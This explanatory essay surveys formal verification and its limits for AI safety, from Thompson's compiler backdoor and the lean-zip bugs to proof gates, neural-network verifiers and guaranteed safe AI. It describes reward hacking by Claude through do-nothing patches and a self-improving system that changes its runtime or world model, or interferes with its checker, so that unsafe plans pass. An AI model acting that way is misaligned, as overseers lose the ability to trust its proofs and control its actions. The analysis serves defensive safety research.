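A compiler can also be wrong on purpose. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained how in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture published in 1984. The attack has three steps:

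1. Change the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password that always works.
2. Change it again so that, whenever it compiles a compiler, it adds both of these changes to the result.
3. Compile the altered source code, install the resulting compiler, and put the original source code back.

The source code of both the compiler and the login program now looks normal. But anyone who recompiles the compiler has to use the installed one, which adds both changes again. Neither reading the source code nor proving it correct will reveal the backdoor, so the guarantee for a compiler that compiles itself depends on the compiler that starts the process.

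A proof about the binary offers better protection. If the specification requires that only registered passwords work, nobody can prove that a login program containing the backdoor meets it. But the proof checker is a compiled program too, and a compromised compiler could make it accept an invalid proof. Building the checker separately with two unrelated compilers makes the attack harder, because the attacker would have to compromise both.

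### The runtime and the hardware

Proofs about programs usually assume that the runtime works. The runtime is the software that supports a program while it runs, for example by giving it memory. A case from April 2026 shows what can happen when the runtime fails.

Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a program that compresses and extracts files, and proved much of it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte with lean-zip and then decompressing the result returns the original data. That theorem would also hold for a program that never compressed anything, but lean-zip's proofs also cover parts of the compression method.

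Kiran Gopinathan (2026), in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, describes an attempt to break a program verified in Lean. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent looking for bugs wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up. The agent then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 malicious files itself. In 105,823,818 runs, the fuzzers found no memory errors in the verified code, but they found two bugs elsewhere.

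One bug was in the parser, the part of lean-zip that reads an archive's header. The header records how much data the archive contains, and the parser requested that much memory without checking the file's actual size. A tiny file whose header listed billions of gigabytes could crash the program. Nobody had proved anything about the parser, so the bug didn't contradict any theorem. It shows that a "verified" program may have unverified parts, and that attackers can look for bugs there. The developers could have prevented it by extending the proofs to the parser, or just by checking the file's size.

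The other bug was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. If n was close to the largest number the computer could represent, the sum wrapped round to a small number. The runtime then reserved about 23 bytes and could write far more data than that, overwriting whatever came next in memory. The bug was in every version of Lean 4 released until then, and it also affected other Lean programs that used the same function. More proofs about lean-zip would not have revealed it, because they would all have assumed that the runtime was correct.

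Gopinathan compares the first bug with a 2011 experiment in which researchers tested compilers with randomly generated programs. They found no bugs in the verified optimisation stages of the CompCert compiler, but found some in its unverified front end. The lean-zip experiment is likewise good evidence that verification works where people have applied it. A runtime bug can also create false confidence in a proof. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, shows Lean appearing to accept a very short, nonsensical proof because of a bug in how it handled text, although the kernel was not at fault.

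Hardware can fail even when the software is correct. In 1994 users discovered that some Intel Pentium processors gave wrong answers to certain division problems. Memory can also change in ways that a formal model rules out. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads parts of a memory chip so rapidly that it flips bits in neighbouring parts it has no permission to change. Manufacturers can formally verify parts of a chip's design and add memory that corrects errors. Users can also repeat an important check on a different type of machine. A random fault is unlikely to make a checker accept a false proof, and even less likely to do so twice.

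### Two large proofs of compiled code

Two projects in late 2026 showed how much code AI can now verify. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Each had at least one harness, a small program that passes a fuzzer's inputs to the library.

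*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) turns 239 harnesses into theorems, with each harness and its library compiled into a RISC-V binary. Each theorem states that the program finishes normally, with no memory errors or failed assertions, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, every response from the operating system that the model allows, and every arrangement of memory. Some harnesses also test whether a library does its job, for instance by compressing and decompressing data, and the proofs then cover that test too.

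In *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), a typical proof took about 600,000 lines of Rocq. Nobody has to read these lines, because Rocq checks them, but people do have to trust the harnesses, the theorem statements, the models of RISC-V and Linux, and the Rocq checker, along with the compiler, operating system and hardware it depends on.

The process found hundreds of bugs. When Claude found one, it could patch the library and prove the patched version correct. This made reward hacking possible, because a program that does nothing never crashes. The researchers therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and audited every patch.

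The proofs cover single-threaded programs on RISC-V, but most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors. A harness also usually calls a library's functions in one fixed order. Lim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a made-up library that reads data in pieces. The library mistakenly compares the size of each request with the total amount of data instead of the amount left. Suppose there are 64 bytes and a program asks for 40 bytes twice. The second request passes the check because 40 is less than 64, but the library reads 16 bytes past the end. A harness that reads only once never triggers the bug, so a proof about that harness can be valid while the library is unsafe.

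Lim and colleagues found that the harnesses for 29 libraries with public proofs called an average of only 22.1% of the available functions. The team built new harnesses that call 89.3% and allow any legal sequence of calls. These are harder to verify because the proof has to cover sequences of any length, and the team has released them as challenges for others to prove.

The other project verified code from Signal, the encrypted messaging service. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe a system from Google DeepMind in which people work with one AI agent to write specifications, and other agents write the proofs. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification, so it is a proof gate. The agents proved four security properties of Signal's handshake, which starts a conversation, and of the procedure that keeps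 changing the keys afterwards:

- Handshake secrecy means that an eavesdropper can't learn the key that two people agree on at the start.
- Authentication means that they can be sure who they are communicating with.
- Forward secrecy means that someone who steals the current keys can't use them to read earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security means that a conversation can become secure again after a theft, once the two people's devices have exchanged fresh keys.

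The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and descriptions of ARM instructions. The work took four weeks, according to reports quoted in Schneier's *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026), and human experts reviewed every specification. The verification found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of Signal it covered. When the researchers tried the system on older versions with known vulnerabilities, it identified the flaws and could not verify the code, which is good evidence that the specifications weren't trivial.

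EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that these proofs cover a test binary for conversations between two people, not Signal's whole code library. Signal's encryption, like other modern encryption, also depends on certain mathematical problems being too hard for an attacker to solve, which nobody has proved. Malicious software on a phone could still read messages from the screen.

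### Which properties, and who checks the rest?

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Alperen Keles (2026) argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead state which properties they have verified. A proof needs no human review, but the definitions, the model and the checker do. Because a proof makes a claim about every case, a mistake in any of these can undermine the whole claim. A bug report makes a much smaller claim, which anyone can confirm by making the program fail.

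Keles thinks this matters more now that AI has made proofs easier to produce. Verification used to take so much work that researchers staked their reputations on it and other experts reviewed the results, so people could usually assume the property was worth proving. Keles guesses that AI has since increased the amount of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold, far more than those experts can review.

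One dispute shows how the label "verified" can cause trouble. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* criticised Cryspen, a company known for verified cryptography, in whose libraries Symbolic Software had published five vulnerabilities. Cryspen replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that verification can eliminate whole classes of bugs from much of a program, which lets reviewers concentrate on the unverified parts. But it also began revising its documentation to make the limits clearer.

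Advocates can reply to Keles that a trusted base is still far easier to review than the code. Leip points out that people can review the checker and the model once and reuse them for many programs, so only the specifications need review each time. In the Signal project, the trusted lines were about 0.4% of the length of the proofs.

That percentage overstates the saving, because nobody would have had to read the proofs anyway. The relevant comparison is with the program, and for a small program the specification and machine model could easily be longer than the code. The advantage grows when many programs share a model, as the 239 harnesses did. Reviewing a model is also easier than finding every bug in a large program, because a reviewer can compare each instruction with the processor's manual instead of working out how all the program's parts might interact.

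Keles and Leip are therefore both right. A small trusted base makes review practical, but someone still has to do the review, and users need to know which property it supports. A proof gate should record the property, model and checker for each change it accepts, not just a verdict of "verified".

### When a system can change its own trusted base

Engineers normally decide when to replace a compiler or runtime. A self-improving system might propose these changes itself, often for good reason, since a faster runtime speeds up everything that runs on it. But the compiler and runtime are part of the trusted base, and changing them can leave an old proof valid but no longer applicable to the system.

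Suppose a system has a proof that it writes only to one folder. The proof assumes that the runtime's "save" command writes only to the requested location. An update to the runtime then makes the command faster by also storing a copy in a shared folder. The program that calls "save" hasn't changed, and its proof still passes the checker. But the proof assumes the old runtime's behavior, and the system now writes outside its folder.

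Selection might even favour such changes. If the gate requires proofs about the program but only measures the runtime's speed, a risky shortcut passes more easily in the runtime than in the program. To avoid this, designers can keep the trusted base fixed or require new evidence when part of it changes.

| What changes | What can go wrong | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Old proofs are about the old requirements | A review of the new specification, and proofs that the system meets it |
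| Proof checker | It accepts false theorems | A proof that it accepts only what the old checker could prove |
| Compiler | Proofs about source code no longer apply to the binary | A proof that it preserves behaviour, or a new proof about the binary |
| Runtime | Commands no longer do what the model says | A proof that the new runtime fits the model |
| Hardware | Instructions or memory behave differently | A proof about the chip's design, and tests of the actual chip |

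Rechecking the old proofs doesn't show that they still apply. In the folder example, the proof would pass because it still contains the old description of "save". Someone has to show that the description is true of the new runtime, or replace it and prove the result again. Old proofs can go out of date, just as the old scores did in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. A gate could record which version of each component a proof depends on and suspend the proof when any of them changes.

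Keeping a proof of this kind up to date takes continuing work. Lean's developers are simplifying its kernel, and de Moura reports that Breitner is making the same changes to con-leche and updating its proof each time. A system that frequently changed its runtime or compiler would have to update its proofs just as often.

The old trusted base also has to check the new one, as in Milawa. If a proposed checker could approve its own installation, a flawed one might accept a false proof that it was sound.

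Finally, a fixed checker has to be protected from the system it checks. De Moura notes that someone submitting a malicious proof could bypass Lean's earlier safeguards by writing files directly or modifying memory, so the kernel has to do its own checks in a separate process. A self-improving system that controls the computer could interfere with that process too. Running the checker on another machine would be safer, if the system can submit proofs to that machine but cannot change its software.

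## Proofs about learned systems that act in the world

A self-improving system may propose changes to its weights as well as to its checker or runtime. Weight changes are hard to put through a proof gate, even though a neural network is mathematically precise. It computes its output through a long but definite series of multiplications, additions and simple comparisons, so anyone with the old and new weights and enough computing power can work out exactly what each version does with a particular input.

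The theorem is harder to state for a neural network than for the sorting program, which needed only two short conditions. Suppose a change moves one weight from 0.31 to 0.32 and adjusts a million others by similar amounts. An engineer could prove that the new network gives a certain output for a certain input, but nobody knows how to write a formula that is true exactly when the new network gives better medical advice than the old one, or when it is harmless.

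The software that runs a language model is easier to specify than the model's behaviour. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project involving Imperial College London and EPFL, which aims to build such software with machine-checked proofs. The proofs would show that the server computes the output determined by the model's weights and arithmetic, and that customers who share a graphics processor can't see one another's queries. These guarantees are valuable because businesses and governments depend on such servers, but a correct server would run a harmful model as accurately as a helpful one.

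### What neural-network verifiers prove

Researchers can prove some properties of a network that they can state in terms of its inputs and outputs. The best known is local robustness, which means that no input within a set distance of a given example changes the network's label. For an example x₀ and a distance ε, the requirement is

label(x) = label(x₀) for every x in which each number differs from its counterpart in x₀ by at most ε.

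Suppose the cleaning robot has a camera with only two pixels, whose brightnesses x₁ and x₂ range from 0 to 1. A tiny network computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and s = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5,

and labels the floor "clean" if s is positive and "dirty" if not. For the image (0.6, 0.4), h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0.2 and s is 0.3, so the label is "clean". Could it change if each pixel changed by up to 0.1?

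A verifier can start by working out the range of each quantity. Here x₁ is between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ is between 0.3 and 0.5, so h₁ is at least 0.8 and h₂ is at most 0.4. It follows that s is at least −0.1, which doesn't settle whether the label can change. This bound is too pessimistic because it takes x₁ to be 0.5 when calculating h₁ and 0.7 when calculating h₂, and one pixel can't have both values. A more precise verifier keeps track of how h₁ and h₂ depend on the pixels. Since x₁ is never below x₂ in this range, h₂ equals x₁ − x₂, so s simplifies to 2x₂ − 0.5. That is at least 0.1, so the label can't change.

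At a distance of 0.14, x₁ may be smaller than x₂, and then h₂ is 0. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. It finds that s is at least 0.02 if x₁ is at least x₂ and above 0.42 otherwise, so the network is still robust. The network is not robust at a distance of 0.2, because the image (0.6, 0.2) gives s = −0.1, and the verifier can report this image as a counterexample.

These splits make large networks hard to verify. Each neuron that could go either way may double the number of cases, so 50 such neurons can produce 2⁵⁰ cases, or about a quadrillion. Good verifiers avoid most of them by finding estimates tight enough to settle many cases at once. Developers compare their tools at an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 16 regular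 and 9 extended sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the next competition, where the organisers again ran every tool on standard hardware to compare speed and scalability.

Verifiers have handled image classifiers with millions of weights, but large language models have hundreds of billions or more. Language also lacks a good equivalent of a small change in brightness, because even adding the word "not" to a sentence should often change the answer.

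Even at full scale, a robustness proof would not show that the network's answers are correct. If the floor in the example is actually dirty, the proof shows that the network gives the same wrong answer for every nearby image. A network that calls every floor clean is robust at any distance, so a gate that checked only robustness would accept it. The proof also covers only the chosen kind of change, and grease on the lens could alter a pixel by far more than 0.14. Many verifiers treat the network's numbers as exact, but real hardware rounds them, so a property proved with a very small margin may not hold when the network runs.

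For language models, a bound on the probability of failure is more practical. PLDI's *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the abstract of a keynote talk, describes methods for certifying properties such as secure code generation and a low risk of catastrophic conversations. It says these methods give stronger guarantees about new cases than benchmarks or red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A simple certificate can come from random sampling. If 3,000 prompts drawn independently from a defined distribution produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate for that distribution is below 0.1%. But a model that answers a million such prompts a day could still fail almost 1,000 times a day, and the bound may not hold for someone who chooses prompts to get a harmful answer.

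### From outputs to effects

To prove anything about a network's effects, designers also need to describe how the world responds to its outputs. This works well for some simple physical systems. Suppose a network controls a room's heating and cooling. Let e be the difference between the room's temperature and the target, let u(e) be the network's adjustment, and suppose the difference at the next step is e + u(e). A verifier might show that

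|e + u(e)| ≤ 0.8|e| for every e between −10 and 10.

Each step then removes at least a fifth of the error. A room that starts 10 degrees off never gets further away, and it comes within 1 degree after at most 11 steps. Here |e| is a Lyapunov function, a measure that shrinks at every step and so shows that a system will settle down. The proof holds for as long as the controller runs, but only if the room follows the equation. If someone opens a window, the next error is no longer e + u(e).

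Finding a Lyapunov function for a complicated system is hard, but checking one is much easier, so the search is well suited to an untrusted AI. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, proposes training neural networks to serve as certificates of this kind and using a small trusted checker to confirm that they are valid.

Advocates of "guaranteed safe AI" want to apply the same approach to much more powerful systems. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proof is the only path to controllable general AI. In their proposal, a network could learn a task and AI tools could then extract what it had learned into ordinary code with a proof, which avoids having to prove things about a giant network directly. They also want proofs about the machines an AI might use. Their examples include computers that nobody can log in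 to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in an approved location.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a general framework. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks a certificate that the AI meets the specification within the world model. The certificate can be a limit on probability, and it can cover several world models if the designers don't know which is right. For a plan π and a set M of world models, it might establish that

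P(harm | π, m) ≤ δ for every m in M,

where δ is the highest acceptable probability of harm. The designers can also measure harm against what would happen if the AI did nothing, so that it isn't blamed for accidents that were going to happen anyway.

A gate for a self-improving system could require a certificate that covers everything a successor might do, but nobody can currently produce one for a large general-purpose network. Designers could instead let the network change freely and have a fixed gatekeeper, like the small checker between the operating system and the disk, check each plan before the system carries it out. The guarantee would then not depend on the successor having good goals. But a more capable successor would be better at finding plans that pass the check, including plans that pass because the world model is wrong.

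### The world model as a second specification

Imagine a system that controls the ventilation in an office for 20 people. It tries to save energy, and the specification requires the concentration of carbon dioxide at the desks to stay below 1,000 parts per million. The world model assumes that fresh air mixes evenly through the room. If people breathe out G litres of carbon dioxide per second and the vents bring in Q litres of fresh air per second, the concentration settles at about

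420 + 1,000,000 × G/Q parts per million,

where 420 is the concentration outdoors. Twenty people breathe out about 0.1 litres per second, so 200 litres of fresh air per second would keep the concentration at 920.

The system considers two plans, each of which brings in 200 litres of air per second. One blows the air across the desks and uses 10 kilowatt-hours a day, while the other brings it in through a vent beside the exhaust and uses 6. The position of the vent makes no difference in the model, so both plans have valid proofs, and the system chooses the one that uses less energy. In the real office, most of the fresh air then goes straight out through the exhaust. If only 40% reaches the desks, the concentration there settles at 1,670.

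The specification correctly described what people wanted at the desks, and the proof contained no mistakes. The assumption about mixing would have done little harm if an engineer had chosen the vent in the usual way. It became dangerous because the system searched for the cheapest plan that passed, and ignoring how air moves made a bad plan look cheap. The simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground exploited a simulator in much the same way.

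Designers can look for such gaps while the system is running. Ammann's programme includes tools that compare new observations with the world model and report anomalies. A certified system could also have a backup controller that turns on all the fans when sensors at the desks read 1,670 where the model predicted 920. But a single sensor beside the vent would not detect the problem. This defence also needs time to work, so it is better suited to slow problems such as stale air than to sudden ones such as an explosion.

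Self-improvement makes the world model harder to protect, because a better world model is one of the main improvements such a system might make. It might correctly propose a new model in which air mixes unevenly, but it might also propose one in which its preferred plan looks safe. A proof can show what follows from each model, but the designers need measurements that the system doesn't control to tell which one describes the actual office. They also shouldn't let a system install a new world model just because more of its plans would pass.

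### Physics, biology and missing data

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, argues that world models will be inadequate for most of the AI threats people worry about. One example is determining whether a new DNA sequence is dangerous. According to the post, predicting precisely what a new virus would do to someone would require simulating the virus and a human body together for years. In 2022 researchers simulated an unusually simple cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes of simulated time. A human body has about 36 trillion cells.

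People are even harder to model. Whether a chatbot's answer spreads misinformation depends on who reads it and what they do with it. It is also unclear what should count as misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

Even a perfect model would need data about the present state of the world. The post cites a project in which Google scientists mapped about one-millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At the same level of detail, a map of a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes. That map would show only the brain's structure, and a simulation would also need data on the brain's activity at the time.

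The post uses the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars as an example of what verification can achieve. Engineers used a formal tool to check the landing software for internal faults, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore have reduced the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

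Another weakness of proofs about machines is that someone can tamper with the machine. A proof that a DNA synthesiser is safe applies to a design, so the buyer still has to find out whether the machine in the laboratory matches that design, with no hidden circuits or manufacturing defects. The post argues that this would take intensive and continuing inspections, whereas anyone can check an ordinary mathematical proof. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine it runs on at all.

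The post also predicted that AI would help much more with proofs than with models and specifications. The recent proofs about Signal and the open-source libraries support the part about proofs. The part about models and specifications is less certain, and the post's evidence for it is now old. AI systems may also become much better at building scientific models, but people will still have to test those models against the world.

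### Margins, probabilities and narrower claims

In a comment on the post, Omohundro agreed with most of its specific points but not with its conclusions. The post had argued that proofs about physical systems would be so valuable that someone would already have produced them if they were practical. Omohundro replied that the past is a poor guide because people will soon face much more powerful adversaries and have AI systems that are much better at mathematics.

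A guarantee doesn't always need an accurate model, because designers can allow a margin for what they don't know. In the office, they could assume only that between 30% and 100% of the fresh air reaches the desks. To stay within the limit in the worst case, the vents would need to bring in about 575 litres per second, almost three times as much as before. The guarantee would then hold wherever the vent was, as long as at least 30% of the air reached the desks. But the gate would reject the good plan that blew 200 litres per second across the desks. The margin also covers only problems that somebody thought of, so it wouldn't help if a faulty heater filled the office with carbon monoxide, which the model leaves out.

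Designers can often choose an easier property to prove. Another commenter pointed out that the makers of a DNA synthesiser could give it a list of forbidden sequences and prove that its software checks every order against the list. They wouldn't have to predict the effect of every possible sequence on the human body. The machine would refuse to make the listed sequences, but a dangerous sequence that nobody had listed would get through. This guarantee is much weaker than a proof that the machine can do no harm, but it is much more achievable.

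Some advocates would also settle for a low probability of harm. The British programme originally aimed for quantitative guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. The post considers even a 1% estimate much less interesting than a guarantee that harm won't happen. A limit of one in a million would be very valuable, but it would have to take account of possible mistakes in the model. If w is the probability that the model is wrong in a way that matters, then

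P(harm) ≤ δ + w.

If δ is one in a million and w is 1%, the total is just over 1%, and reducing δ further would barely lower it. Aircraft designers can reduce w by learning from decades of flights and accidents, but a self-improving system may have no such record for its newest plans. Its search also favours plans that look good because of errors in the model, so w is probably higher for the plan it chooses than for a typical plan.

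The objections about physics and biology matter least for properties inside a computer, such as who can log in or which programs can read a model's weights. Ammann points to HACMS, an American defence research programme whose verified components included the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system. These components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The proofs covered only the software and not how the helicopter flew, but they made it harder for an attacker to take over its computer.

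Tampering is harder to rule out. Tegmark and Omohundro propose sensors that detect it and erase the machine's secret keys, but the owner then has to trust the sensors. Omohundro also uses Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in neighbouring memory, as an example of an adversary working below the level a model describes. The proposed solution is to design chips that provably behave as the digital model requires. The guarantee would then depend on a model of the chip's physics. This would make an attack harder, but the new model could also have gaps.

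### The move towards cybersecurity

The best-funded test of these ideas has changed direction since it began. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, launched its Safeguarded AI programme under Dalrymple in 2024 to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA planned to give a non-profit organisation £18 million to develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper. Other teams would apply it to areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

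In late 2025 ARIA dropped the machine-learning part of the plan, and it later made cybersecurity the main focus of the applications. Ammann, who now directs the programme, gives two reasons for the changes. General-purpose AI had improved faster than expected, so the £18 million went to tools for modelling and verification instead. International agreement on using gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient.

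The tools are meant to let many AI agents work on models and proofs at once, and to help people review the results. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. The programme is therefore funding ways to show reviewers hidden assumptions and unusual cases. It also funds research on how the people affected by a system can help decide which risks are acceptable, which a verifier cannot determine.

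Ammann is still interested in applications in the physical world, and the plan lists power grids, medical devices and clinical trials as later possibilities. The programme runs until the end of 2027. Cybersecurity comes first because the need is urgent and the methods already work there on a small scale.

Others have moved in the same direction. A newsletter that used to cover progress in guaranteed safe AI became *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025) and now focuses on security. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, a LessWrong post, warns that one verified component can be very strong while the system around it still has many vulnerabilities. It still supports using proofs to secure infrastructure such as SSH, the standard software for logging in to remote computers, because some plans for controlling AI depend on that infrastructure.

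*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It includes verification because people can't fully monitor what AI agents do, and because AI-written code and proofs could finally make verification affordable on a large scale. Even for access control, though, cheaper proofs would help mainly with faulty code, not with stolen passwords or careless staff.
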